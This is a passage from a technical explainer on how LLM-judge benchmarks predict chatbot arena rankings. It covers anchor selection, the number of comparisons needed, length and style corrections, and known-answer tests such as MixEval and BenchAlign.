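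| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

Comparing every model with an average anchor predicted Arena's order almost as well as comparing all pairs did, with about a tenth of the comparisons. But o3 was the worst anchor with every judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the reported values are consistent with a ranking of 21 models in which using o3 as the anchor put 71 of the 210 pairs in the opposite order from Arena, compared with 44 for the best anchor, Qwen3 32B.

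The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Llama 4 Maverick ranked low and was one of the worst anchors for reproducing the all-pairs ranking, with a tau of 0.827. With GPT-OSS 120B as judge, however, it reached an above-average 0.922, and for most judges the rankings it produced as anchor had close to average agreement with Arena. A much weaker anchor clearly does worse. When the test was repeated with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, using Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023, as the anchor gave a tau of only 0.600 with the all-pairs ranking, while using Mixtral 8x22B gave 0.964.

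Gao and colleagues had already seen signs of the same pattern among strong anchors. They tried each of their 18 models as the anchor and found that, for most strong judges, the benchmark matched Arena less well when the anchor had a higher Arena rating. Two studies with different models and judges thus provide evidence against the common practice of comparing every model with the best one available.

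Which middling model to choose is less clear. The anchors whose rankings best matched a judge's all-pairs ranking were often not the ones whose rankings best matched Arena's. For example, Qwen3 235B A22B was a below-average anchor for matching the all-pairs ranking with all five judges, but with four of them it was among the top three for matching Arena. With so many anchors to choose from, some will match Arena unusually well by luck, so a developer shouldn't expect results as good as those in the "best anchor" column.

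### How the anchor's effect compares with the judge's

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters as much as the judge, and often more. Between the best and worst of their five judges, tau with Arena differed by 0.18 when every pair was compared. Between the best and worst anchors, it differed by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. (These anchor figures come from the paper's full tables, which differ slightly from its summary table.)

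This comparison makes the anchor look more important than it is, because the gap between best and worst tends to be larger among 22 options than among five. One very bad anchor, o3, also accounts for much of the gap among anchors, which is between 0.13 and 0.20 without it. Standard deviations are a fairer comparison. They are 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors and about 0.06 across judges, so the choice of anchor and the choice of judge matter about equally. The judges were also all competent open models, and a wider selection would have included worse ones, such as the early Mistral 7B in Gao and colleagues' test.

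The two effects also seem to add together, since both strong and weak judges lost accuracy with a bad anchor. Avoiding the strongest model as the anchor costs nothing, whereas a better judge may cost more per judgment.

### Informative comparisons

Strong anchors do badly largely because they waste comparisons. If the anchor beats both A and B on a prompt by the same margin, that prompt gives no information about which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for a pair of models if the judge's verdict on A against the anchor differs from its verdict on B against the anchor. An anchor's informativeness is the share of all combinations of a prompt and a pair of models that are informative.

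Suppose a fraction $q$ of the models beat the anchor on some prompt and the rest lose. Two models drawn at random then get different verdicts with a probability of about

$$2q(1-q)$$

The probability that two randomly chosen models get different results against the anchor on a prompt is highest, at 0.5, when half the models beat the anchor. It falls to 0.18 when either a tenth or nine tenths of them do. An anchor near the middle of the field keeps this probability near its maximum on more prompts.

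With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, informativeness ranged from 45.5 percent for o3 to 61.1 percent for o3-mini. It can exceed 50 percent because Arena-Hard's judge has five possible verdicts, which distinguish narrow losses from heavy ones. Many benchmarks discard this distinction when they calculate win rates. The o3 model beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts would have added nothing to a ranking that counted only wins, ties and losses.

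Anchors with higher informativeness reproduced the all-pairs ranking better, and informativeness explained 59 percent of the variation in tau. Informativeness is less closely related to tau with Arena's ranking. Across the 22 anchors, that correlation is about 0.65 for DeepSeek-V3, but it drops to about 0.38 without o3, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 21 anchors. Informativeness is therefore useful for ruling out a bad anchor, but it doesn't help much in choosing among reasonable ones.

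A developer can estimate an anchor's informativeness before paying for a full run. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew 10 prompts and a few models at random and calculated the informativeness of all 22 possible anchors. With at least eight models, the estimates correlated above 0.91 with the full results, and with three models the correlation was still above 0.86. The strongest and weakest models consistently ranked among the three least informative anchors. With eight models, this pilot takes at most 1,760 judgments, about a tenth of a full run with one anchor.

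Whether an anchor is in the middle depends on which models the benchmark has to rank. Arena-Hard v2.0 uses o3-mini for its hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. For the models of 2025, o3-mini was the most informative anchor, but it is much too strong for small models. When Lushtaku and colleagues tested several small models with the same judge, Tiny-Aya-Global, Apertus-8B and EuroLLM-9B won 2, 2 and 1 percent of comparisons on v2.0, with overlapping intervals. On the original Arena-Hard, which uses the older GPT-4 as its anchor, they won 20, 13 and 7 percent, and the intervals did not overlap. The prompts also differ between the versions, but win rates as close to zero as those on v2.0 leave little room to distinguish models.

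The strongest models of late 2026 pose the opposite problem, because they would probably beat o3-mini on most prompts. A developer working on one of them needs a stronger anchor, such as a recent model that ranks somewhat below the best. Changing the anchor changes every score, so the developer has to run the older models against the new anchor before comparing them with new ones.

### How many comparisons a benchmark needs

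If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 500 comparisons and a win rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval is 4.4 percentage points either way. In Elo points, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

which gives an interval of about 30 points either way. The interval is wider for a model that beats a weak anchor 90 percent of the time, at about 51 Elo points either way, even though its win rate is uncertain by only 2.6 percentage points. A narrow interval around a very high or very low win rate can therefore look more precise than it is.

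These intervals describe one model's rating relative to the anchor. The difference between two candidates' ratings includes the errors in both, so if those errors are independent, its margin of error is about ±43 points after each candidate has been compared with the anchor 500 times. Comparing the candidates directly 500 times would reduce that to ±30. Judging each pair of answers in both orders helps less than doubling the number of prompts, because both verdicts are about the same two answers.

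Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs to tell two models apart through an anchor. They used a sign test, which counts the prompts on which A did better against the anchor than B did, and ignores prompts on which they did equally well. Let $p$ be A's share of the informative prompts. For an 80 percent chance of detecting A's lead with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of informative prompts must be at least

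$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

A split of 55 to 45 needs 617 informative prompts. Dividing by the anchor's informativeness gives the total.

| Split between the two models | Informative prompts | Total at 61% informative | Total at 45% informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65 to 35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |

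Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60 to 40 split with either kind of anchor, but not a 55 to 45 split, even with the best anchor. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size of each win as well as its direction, lowers the requirement for a 55 to 45 split from 1,143 prompts to 930 at average informativeness, which is still more than 750. The one-sided test assumes that the developer predicted in advance which model is better. Without that assumption, the number of informative prompts needed rises from 617 to 783.

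The leads at the top of Arena are smaller still. A 15-point lead is a 52.2 to 47.8 split, which the 2,000 direct votes mentioned earlier would detect only about half the time. If the same split held among informative prompts, detecting it would take about 3,300 of them, or about 5,400 prompts in total with an anchor as good as o3-mini. No standard benchmark is that large, so a developer who sees two models a few points apart on 500 or 750 prompts should usually treat them as tied.

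Adding prompts does not make every anchor work well. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the average anchor's tau with Arena rose with the number of prompts and, at about 600, came close to the tau from comparing all pairs of models. With o3 as the anchor, tau remained far lower even with all 750 prompts. Uninformative comparisons explain part of that gap, but comparing models with o3 may also have brought out preferences that do not carry over to comparisons between the other models.

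### Alternatives to a single anchor

Comparing all pairs of three models takes three judgments per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore advise against using an anchor for so few models. They also advise against it when the developer needs only certain comparisons. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a new training method improves on the old one can compare the two resulting models directly, as long as nobody uses the results to rank other pairs.

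For a longer list of models, the developer could add more anchors or more prompts. In theory, spreading a fixed number of independent comparisons over all pairs gives more precise ratings than comparing every model with one anchor. If the models are about equally strong, this halves the variance of the difference between any two candidates' ratings, because candidates no longer have to be compared through a third model.

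Comparisons on the same prompt are not independent, however. If a prompt happens to suit one model, it affects every comparison that model takes part in. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ prompts with $k$ comparisons each, so that $N = nk$. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between comparisons on the same prompt. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk} = \frac{k\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{N}$$

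For a fixed number of judgments $N$, this is smallest when $k$ is 1. Gao and colleagues found the same in practice. When they kept the total number of judgments constant and made more comparisons on fewer prompts, the average correlation with Arena and the lower end of its confidence interval both fell. They recommend spending the budget on more prompts, but that budget includes only judgments. Each new prompt also needs answers from the models, and if these are long and expensive, reusing existing answers in more comparisons may be cheaper.

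Extra anchors still reduce the risk of a bad choice. As Don-Yehiya and colleagues added randomly chosen anchors, agreement with the all-pairs ranking rose and varied less. But one random anchor already had an average tau of 0.92, compared with 0.82 when the strongest model was the anchor, so most of the benefit came from not using the strongest model. Several anchors make more sense when candidates vary so much in strength that no single model is close to all of them. Lushtaku and colleagues compare a new model with many models from an arena, which also lets them estimate its rating.

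In a tournament, the choice of each opponent depends on the results so far. Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a method called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking for adding a model to an existing ranking. It works much like a binary search. After comparing the new model with one opponent, the software updates the new model's Bradley-Terry rating and picks a next opponent rated close to the new estimate. A ranking of $M$ models needs about $\log_2 M$ opponents, rounded up, which is five for a list of 20 and nine for a list as long as Arena's 427. They report nearly the same performance as comparing the new model with every model in the ranking.

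*Fewer Battles, More Gain* also selects pairs adaptively, using the variance of the estimated ratings to choose which battles to run. *Arena-Lite*, a 2025 paper that Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite, compares models directly in tournaments instead of against an anchor. A knockout tournament among $M$ models takes $M-1$ matches per prompt, the same number as comparing one of the models with all the others, but more of the matches are between strong models. Weaker models drop out early, so their order is less certain.

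Comparisons between close opponents are more informative, but judges are also least consistent on them, as GPT-4 Turbo's results on similar models showed. A tournament should therefore give each model several close opponents instead of relying on one narrow result. Tournaments also take more work to run and reproduce, because a model's opponents depend on earlier results.

A simple way to choose among 20 checkpoints is to compare each with one earlier checkpoint of middling quality, then compare the best three directly with each other. The second round should use new prompts, because part of the top three's lead in the first round was probably due to luck with the prompts.

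## Correcting for answer length and formatting

A developer can raise a model's score on an automatic benchmark just by telling the model to write more. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 70B, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They tested the model without added instructions and with four one-line style instructions, two of which concern Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headers, bold text and lists.

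| Instruction | Average tokens per answer | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much Markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Never use Markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail made the answers 38 percent longer and raised the score from 44.5 to 53.5. These scores are win rates against the anchor, so the gain is worth about 63 Elo points, over four times the 15-point leads common near the top of Arena. After a correction for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. Intervals on the Arena-Hard leaderboard are two to three points either way, so that difference could be chance. (The same leaderboard lists the ordinary model at 55.7 without explaining the discrepancy, so these scores are comparable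 only with each other.)

None of the instructions improved the corrected score for Llama or the two other models in the experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some lowered it considerably. Heavy Markdown lowered Llama's corrected score by 6.8 points. Asking for detail lowered the other two models' corrected scores by 4.3 points each, although it had slightly raised their uncorrected scores. Either the instructions made the answers worse in other ways, or the correction subtracted more than the judge had awarded for style.

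People also favour long answers. In the arena described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), the first answer won 67 percent of battles when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the second, and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. A judge that favours long answers may therefore still predict votes well, but it causes errors when it rewards length more or less than voters do.

### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

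The first widely used correction came from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the anchor's. To estimate this, they fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts on model $m$ against the anchor $b$:

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

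The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number into a probability. The $\theta$ terms are the general strengths of the two models. In the length term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths, and $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences. Because the tanh function flattens out, extra length hardly counts beyond a certain point. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the anchor, where $d_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$.

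With the length term set to zero, the sum inside the logistic function becomes $t_x = (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x + \theta_m - \theta_b$ for instruction $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the resulting probabilities over AlpacaEval's $N = 805$ instructions, as a percentage:

$$\text{LC win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-t_x}}$$

After the correction, the anchor still scores exactly 50 percent against itself, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of 30 percent into 70 percent. The difficulty terms come from one joint fit over all models, but the other terms are fit separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.

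Length control worked well against simple padding in 2024. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Some models still gained from writing more. Claude 2.1's length-controlled rate rose from 25.3 to 30.3 percent when it was told to be detailed.

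The correction also raised Spearman's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 on 38 models, though the evidence for the improvement was suggestive (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues reported that this was the highest correlation of any automatic benchmark they knew of. In Li and colleagues' comparison on 20 models, the same corrected benchmark reached only 0.919.

The correction made a new kind of cheating possible. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the anchor's and about as long. Because the short answers would lose and the full-length ones would win, the fit would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced an ordinary win rate of 3.7 percent but a length-controlled rate of 25.9 percent. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty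 on large values of $\phi_m$, so that the fit attributes losses to the model before attributing them to length. The penalty reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 percent, still over three times the ordinary rate.

### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar idea to human votes. Many people had wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* pointed to the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing slightly too many requests.

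Style control adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k c_k z_k)}}, \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as a tiny one. Normalizing puts the features on a common scale. A single fit estimates both the strengths $\xi$ and the style coefficients $c_k$, and the leaderboard uses only the strengths.

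LMSYS found coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 Elo points, while an increase of one standard deviation in lists, headers or bold text adds three to five.

Suppose A beats B in 55 percent of battles. The log-odds are $\ln(55/45) = 0.201$, a lead of 35 Elo points. A typically writes 600 tokens with six list items, and B writes 400 tokens with two. The relative differences are $200/1000 = 0.2$ for length and $4/8 = 0.5$ for lists. If each happens to equal one standard deviation, and headers and bold text are the same, then style contributes $0.249 + 0.031 = 0.280$. The corrected difference in strength is

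$$\xi_A - \xi_B = 0.201 - 0.280 = -0.079$$

which puts B ahead by 14 Elo points. With answers of equal style, the formula predicts that A would win 48 percent of battles.

If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same amount, we could not tell from the votes whether voters liked A's length or its content. The estimate of length's effect therefore relies on each model's answers varying in length from prompt to prompt. It also assumes that length has the same effect in every battle, whereas AlpacaEval's method fits a separate length effect for each model.

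On the August 2024 leaderboard, style control moved GPT-4o mini from sixth to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. Correcting for formatting alone also moved GPT-4o mini to eleventh, but some of that drop may reflect length, because long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

### Whether style should count

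LMSYS argues for the correction on the grounds that a single rating mixes together different strengths, such as the accuracy of a terse model and the long, attractive answers of a weaker one. There is some evidence that style can hide poor content. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that they rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

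One objection to this correction is that length and layout are often part of what makes an answer good. A worked explanation of a maths problem is longer than the bare result and usually more useful, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. When a model writes an unusually long answer because it has more to say, the regression attributes the voters' approval to length. LMSYS acknowledged this, calling its analysis observational and proposing randomized trials of length and formatting.

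Scale AI's results suggest that the problem is real. Its arena also corrects for loading time, because users preferred answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that something it didn't measure explains the preference. Slower answers could, for example, sometimes have been better. Correcting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second to seventh. If that reasoning had improved its answers, the correction removed some of the benefit from its ranking.

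The choice of features to control for is also debatable. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena acknowledged that good answers may also tend to sound more positive, so controlling for sentiment raises the same difficulty.

A style-controlled rating estimates what voters would prefer if answers were alike on a few measured features, so it isn't a pure measure of quality. The uncorrected preference may be more relevant to a developer choosing a model to release, because users will see the answers with their length and formatting intact. Predicting a leaderboard doesn't require deciding which rating is fairer, because the operator has already chosen what to correct.

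### Using the same correction on both sides

Suppose the judge and the voters agree on how far A would lead B at equal style. A's answers are longer by an amount $z$. This adds $c_J z$ to A's lead with the judge and $c_V z$ with the voters. The error in the predicted lead then depends on which side has a correction:

| Benchmark | Arena ratings | Error in A's predicted lead |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Uncorrected | $(c_J - c_V)z$ |
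| Corrected | Uncorrected | $-c_V z$ |
| Uncorrected | Corrected | $c_J z$ |
| Corrected | Corrected | 0 |

If the judge and the voters both favor longer answers, correcting only the benchmark improves the prediction when $c_J$ is more than twice $c_V$ and worsens it otherwise. Length-controlled AlpacaEval probably benefited from such an imbalance. Chatbot Arena had no style control in April 2024, yet correcting AlpacaEval for length brought the two rankings closer together, as you would expect if AlpacaEval's judge rewarded length far more than voters did. Developers had also been submitting models with very long answers, so the judge's bias distorted AlpacaEval's ranking more.

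Li and colleagues' Arena-Hard results show the value of matching the corrections. The four rows below cover the same 20 models from early 2024. The number of reversed pairs, out of 190, is calculated from their reported Kendall's tau.

| Arena-Hard | Arena ratings | Spearman's rho | Agreement with confidence | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | All English prompts, uncorrected | 93.2% | 90.9% | 19 |
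| Uncorrected | Hard English prompts, uncorrected | 96.7% | 98.6% | 12 |
| Uncorrected | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 94.9% | 94.4% | 14 |
| Style-controlled | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% | 6 |

The last row is the source of the often-quoted claim that Arena-Hard has a 98.6 percent correlation with human preference. In that comparison, both sides had style control and the votes came only from hard English prompts, the kind Arena-Hard itself uses. The figure does not describe agreement with the overall leaderboard. Against uncorrected ratings for all English prompts, the benchmark reversed about three times as many pairs. (The 98.6 in the second row is a coincidence, and it is an agreement score, not a correlation.)

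The 98.6 percent figure still shows that GPT-4 Turbo could order these models almost as voters did when the prompts were similar and style was controlled for. Anyone who quotes it as the expected accuracy for a new model's place on the Text leaderboard assumes that those conditions still hold.

Arena's Text leaderboard now uses style control by default. Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025, after noticing that style affects votes on search answers differently, and its changelog shows no reversal up to late October 2026. Arena's public leaderboard data includes text, vision, search and document ratings both with and without style control. The ratings for web development, images and video have no style-controlled version.

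A benchmark meant to predict the default Text ratings should therefore use style control too. LMArena's open-source ranking code includes the calculation, which a developer can run on a judge's verdicts instead of votes. The developer must fit the style coefficients to those verdicts, because the aim is to remove the judge's preference for length, not the voters'. The style features should also match the arena's. For example, LMSYS counted headers, lists and bold passages, while the Arena-Hard paper used their density per token.

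To predict the uncorrected ratings instead, the developer can add the voters' style effect back to the corrected benchmark scores, using coefficients fitted to published Arena votes. In the example above, if the benchmark correctly put B ahead by 14 points at equal style, the developer would add 49 points to A's score for its longer answers and extra lists, which gives A's actual lead of 35 points.

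## Predicting arena rank from tests with known answers

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench all depend on a judge model, which adds its own errors to the prediction. The alternative is to give models questions with known answers, such as multiple-choice exams and maths problems, and count how many they get right. This needs no anchor and avoids position bias and rewards for padding. Scores on such tests have matched Arena's order closely when the models differed widely in strength, but they are much less reliable for models of similar ability. Giving some questions more weight can help, but weights chosen using one set of models often predict poorly for others.

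### MixEval's matched questions

Existing tests have good answer keys, but their mix of questions is unlike what people ask chatbots. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the mix while keeping the answer keys. They trained a language model to find user questions and requests in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected about two million. They also pooled the questions from 18 existing tests, including TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). They then used an embedding model to match each web query to the most similar test question, within a length limit.

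MixEval has 4,000 questions matched in this way, nearly a third from TriviaQA and a fifth from MMLU. MixEval-Hard is a harder subset of 1,000. Ni and colleagues were more likely to pick a question for it if models got the question wrong, with strong models' mistakes counting more, and they kept the mix of topics close to the original.

MixEval had a Spearman's rho of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 1 May 2024, and MixEval-Hard had 0.96. When Ni and colleagues drew the same share of questions from each test at random, the correlation was clearly lower, so matching individual questions helped. Their comparison with other benchmarks is less reliable because they took those scores from public leaderboards, so each correlation covers a different set of models, sometimes fewer than 15.

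The 0.96 correlation also covers models of widely varying strength. The paper lists scores and Arena ratings for 34 models, with ratings from 927 (MPT-7B-Chat) to 1,287 (GPT-4o). MixEval-Hard's rho works out at 0.97 across all 34, but only about 0.57 among the 13 models that scored between 40 and 51. Claude 3 Haiku causes much of that drop. It scored 42.8, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 43.0, but its Arena rating was 76 points higher, which implies that it would win about 61 percent of their battles.

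### Which tests tracked votes

More recently, in *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same NVIDIA base model into a chat assistant. They ran the ten assistants through 20 benchmarks and collected blind votes on them at a conference and online. The table gives Spearman's rho between benchmark scores and the human ratings, without style control.

| Measure | How it is scored | Rho with human ratings |
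|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Judge model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | Judge model | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Known answers | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Known answers | 0.77 |
| BBEH (hard reasoning puzzles) | Known answers | 0.75 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | Known answers | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition maths) | Known answers | −0.30 |
| Median length of the model's answers | Counted | 0.78 |

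With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from zero, so the order of the middle rows means little. Still, the two judged chat benchmarks predicted arena rank best, and competition maths did not predict it. The model with the highest AIME score ranked eighth of ten in the arena. Its training on long reasoning helped it solve maths problems, but in the arena its reasoning often used up the space for an answer.

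Answer length predicted the votes about as well as the science and reasoning tests did. GPQA's correlation with the votes may also be partly due to formatting. Two models mostly failed to end with the required answer line, which cut their GPQA scores to 2.3 and 10.3 percent, well below what guessing would give. Both were among the three models that voters liked least, so GPQA ranked them correctly partly because of their formatting rather than their knowledge of science.

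In older studies, broad tests correlate with Arena better than specialized ones. Ni and colleagues found correlations above 0.5 for 10 of 13 general tests but for only one of eight specialized tests. That one was the school maths test GSM8K, at 0.78, while the programming test MBPP reached 0.28. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.86 between Arena ratings and an average of task scores over 13 models. A narrow subset of the tasks accounts for most of that correlation.

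Lists of the most predictive tests don't carry over well from one set of models to another. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) found that PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, was among the tests that best tracked human ratings. In Ni and colleagues' data, PIQA was one of the specialized tests with a correlation of 0.5 or less.

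### General ability as the common cause

A test can correlate strongly with votes without measuring anything that voters care about in particular. Suppose a model's arena rating is its general ability $g$ plus a part that depends on things like tone and layout, and its test score is $g$ plus a part specific to the test. If the two specific parts are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and general ability has a variance of $\sigma^2$, the correlation between rating and score is

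$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}$$

The correlation is 0.9 when general ability varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 3, and 0.5 when the standard deviation is 1. In both cases, the test contains no information about tone or layout.

Schaeffer and colleagues paid annotators to compare four Llama 2 chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, against GPT-3.5 on more than 13,000 prompts and conversations. Most of the 160 tests they examined correlated strongly with these ratings. But the four models differ mainly in size, and a larger model in the same family usually does better both on tests and in conversation. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so about seven of the 160 tests would match the human order perfectly even if every test ranked the models at random.

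Schaeffer and colleagues also found three underlying dimensions in the correlations between tests and human ratings. With only four models, the analysis can't find more than three, so that number is not evidence about what people value. The cases where human ratings didn't rise with test scores are more informative. Ratings on safety and adversarial prompts tended to fall as test scores rose, and ratings for help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, were unrelated to most tests.

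A simple check is to predict the votes from something that doesn't measure preference, such as model size or release date. If this predicts the votes as well as the test does, the test adds no information beyond general ability.

Another check is whether changes in a model's benchmark score predict changes in its rating. After the first round of votes, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training. The changes in benchmark scores and human ratings were not clearly correlated (rho = −0.19). Most of the benchmark changes were small, and ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But one model gained 172 Elo points relative to NVIDIA's own chat version after its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, even though the ratings were style-controlled.

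### Fitting weights to a few models

If some tests track votes better than others, a regression can give those tests more weight. Such a regression is hard to fit reliably because there are usually far more tests than models with human ratings.

Suppose a developer has two models with human ratings. Model A scores 80 on both maths and trivia and is rated 80, and model B scores 60 on both and is rated 60. Putting all the weight on maths fits these ratings exactly, and so does putting it all on trivia. For a new model that scores 90 on maths and 50 on trivia, the first set of weights predicts 90 and the second predicts 50. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, would split the weight equally and predict 70, but only because of that penalty, since every split fits the two ratings exactly. Adding more tests makes the problem worse, and so does using models whose scores on different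 tests rise and fall together.

Schaeffer and colleagues used about 150 test scores to fit the ratings of three of their four Llama models at a time, then predicted the ratings of the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but the researchers warn against reading much into this. Their caution is justified, because predicting the ratings of a 34-billion-parameter model from those of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions takes little more than interpolation.

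A regression can also look better than it is if the models used to fit it are included in the test. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) collected 776 satisfaction ratings of seven voice assistants after ten-minute conversations. The plain average of about 16,000 test items had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with satisfaction, and a ridge regression on 100 selected items reached 0.98. But each run fitted the regression to six of the assistants and then calculated the correlation on all seven. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the figure, but say that the weighted items still did better than plain scores on the held-out models.

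Another experiment in the same paper shows that fitting can make predictions worse. The task was to predict 18 audio models' scores on the full benchmark from a small sample of items, using 12 models to fit and six to test. With 50 random items, the plain average correlated 0.86 with the full score on the held-out models, while a ridge regression on random items correlated only 0.79. The regression was worse at all six sample sizes reported, from 10 items to 200.

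### BenchAlign

With thousands of models, fitting weights becomes more practical. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, introduced BenchAlign, which learns a weight for every question. They used results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard for 4,364 models on 21,065 questions. If $x_{i,m}$ is 1 when model $i$ answers question $m$ correctly and 0 otherwise, the model's score is

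$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{i,m}$$

For every pair in which the target ranking puts model $i$ above model $j$, the training adds a loss of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

and looks for the weights that make the total smallest. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a weighted test score in place of a freely fitted strength. A weight can be negative, in which case a correct answer lowers the model's score.

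Gutierrez and colleagues based the target rankings on scores from reward models, not on arena votes. The reward models scored each language model's answers to the 541 prompts of IFEval, an instruction-following test, for qualities such as helpfulness or honesty. BenchAlign's results therefore show how well one automatic evaluation can reproduce another, and its accuracy on human votes could be lower.

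The baselines for BenchAlign were the unweighted score, the best single task of the 52, a randomly chosen task, and two methods for shrinking benchmarks, metabench and tinyBenchmarks. The last two generally did about as well as the unweighted score, which they are designed to reproduce. The table gives Spearman's rho on models left out of the fitting, either all those above 70 billion parameters or a random tenth of the list.

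| Target ranking | Models tested | Unweighted | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | Above 70B | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | Random tenth | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness (GPT-2) | Above 70B | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Helpfulness (GPT-2) | Random tenth | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Verbosity (ArmoRM) | Above 70B | 0.10 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Verbosity (ArmoRM) | Random tenth | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

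For models larger than any in the training set, BenchAlign's weights still helped predict the helpfulness ranking from the reward model ArmoRM. They put 78 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 54 percent for the unweighted score. On the GPT-2 reward model's ranking, however, they did no better than the best single task.

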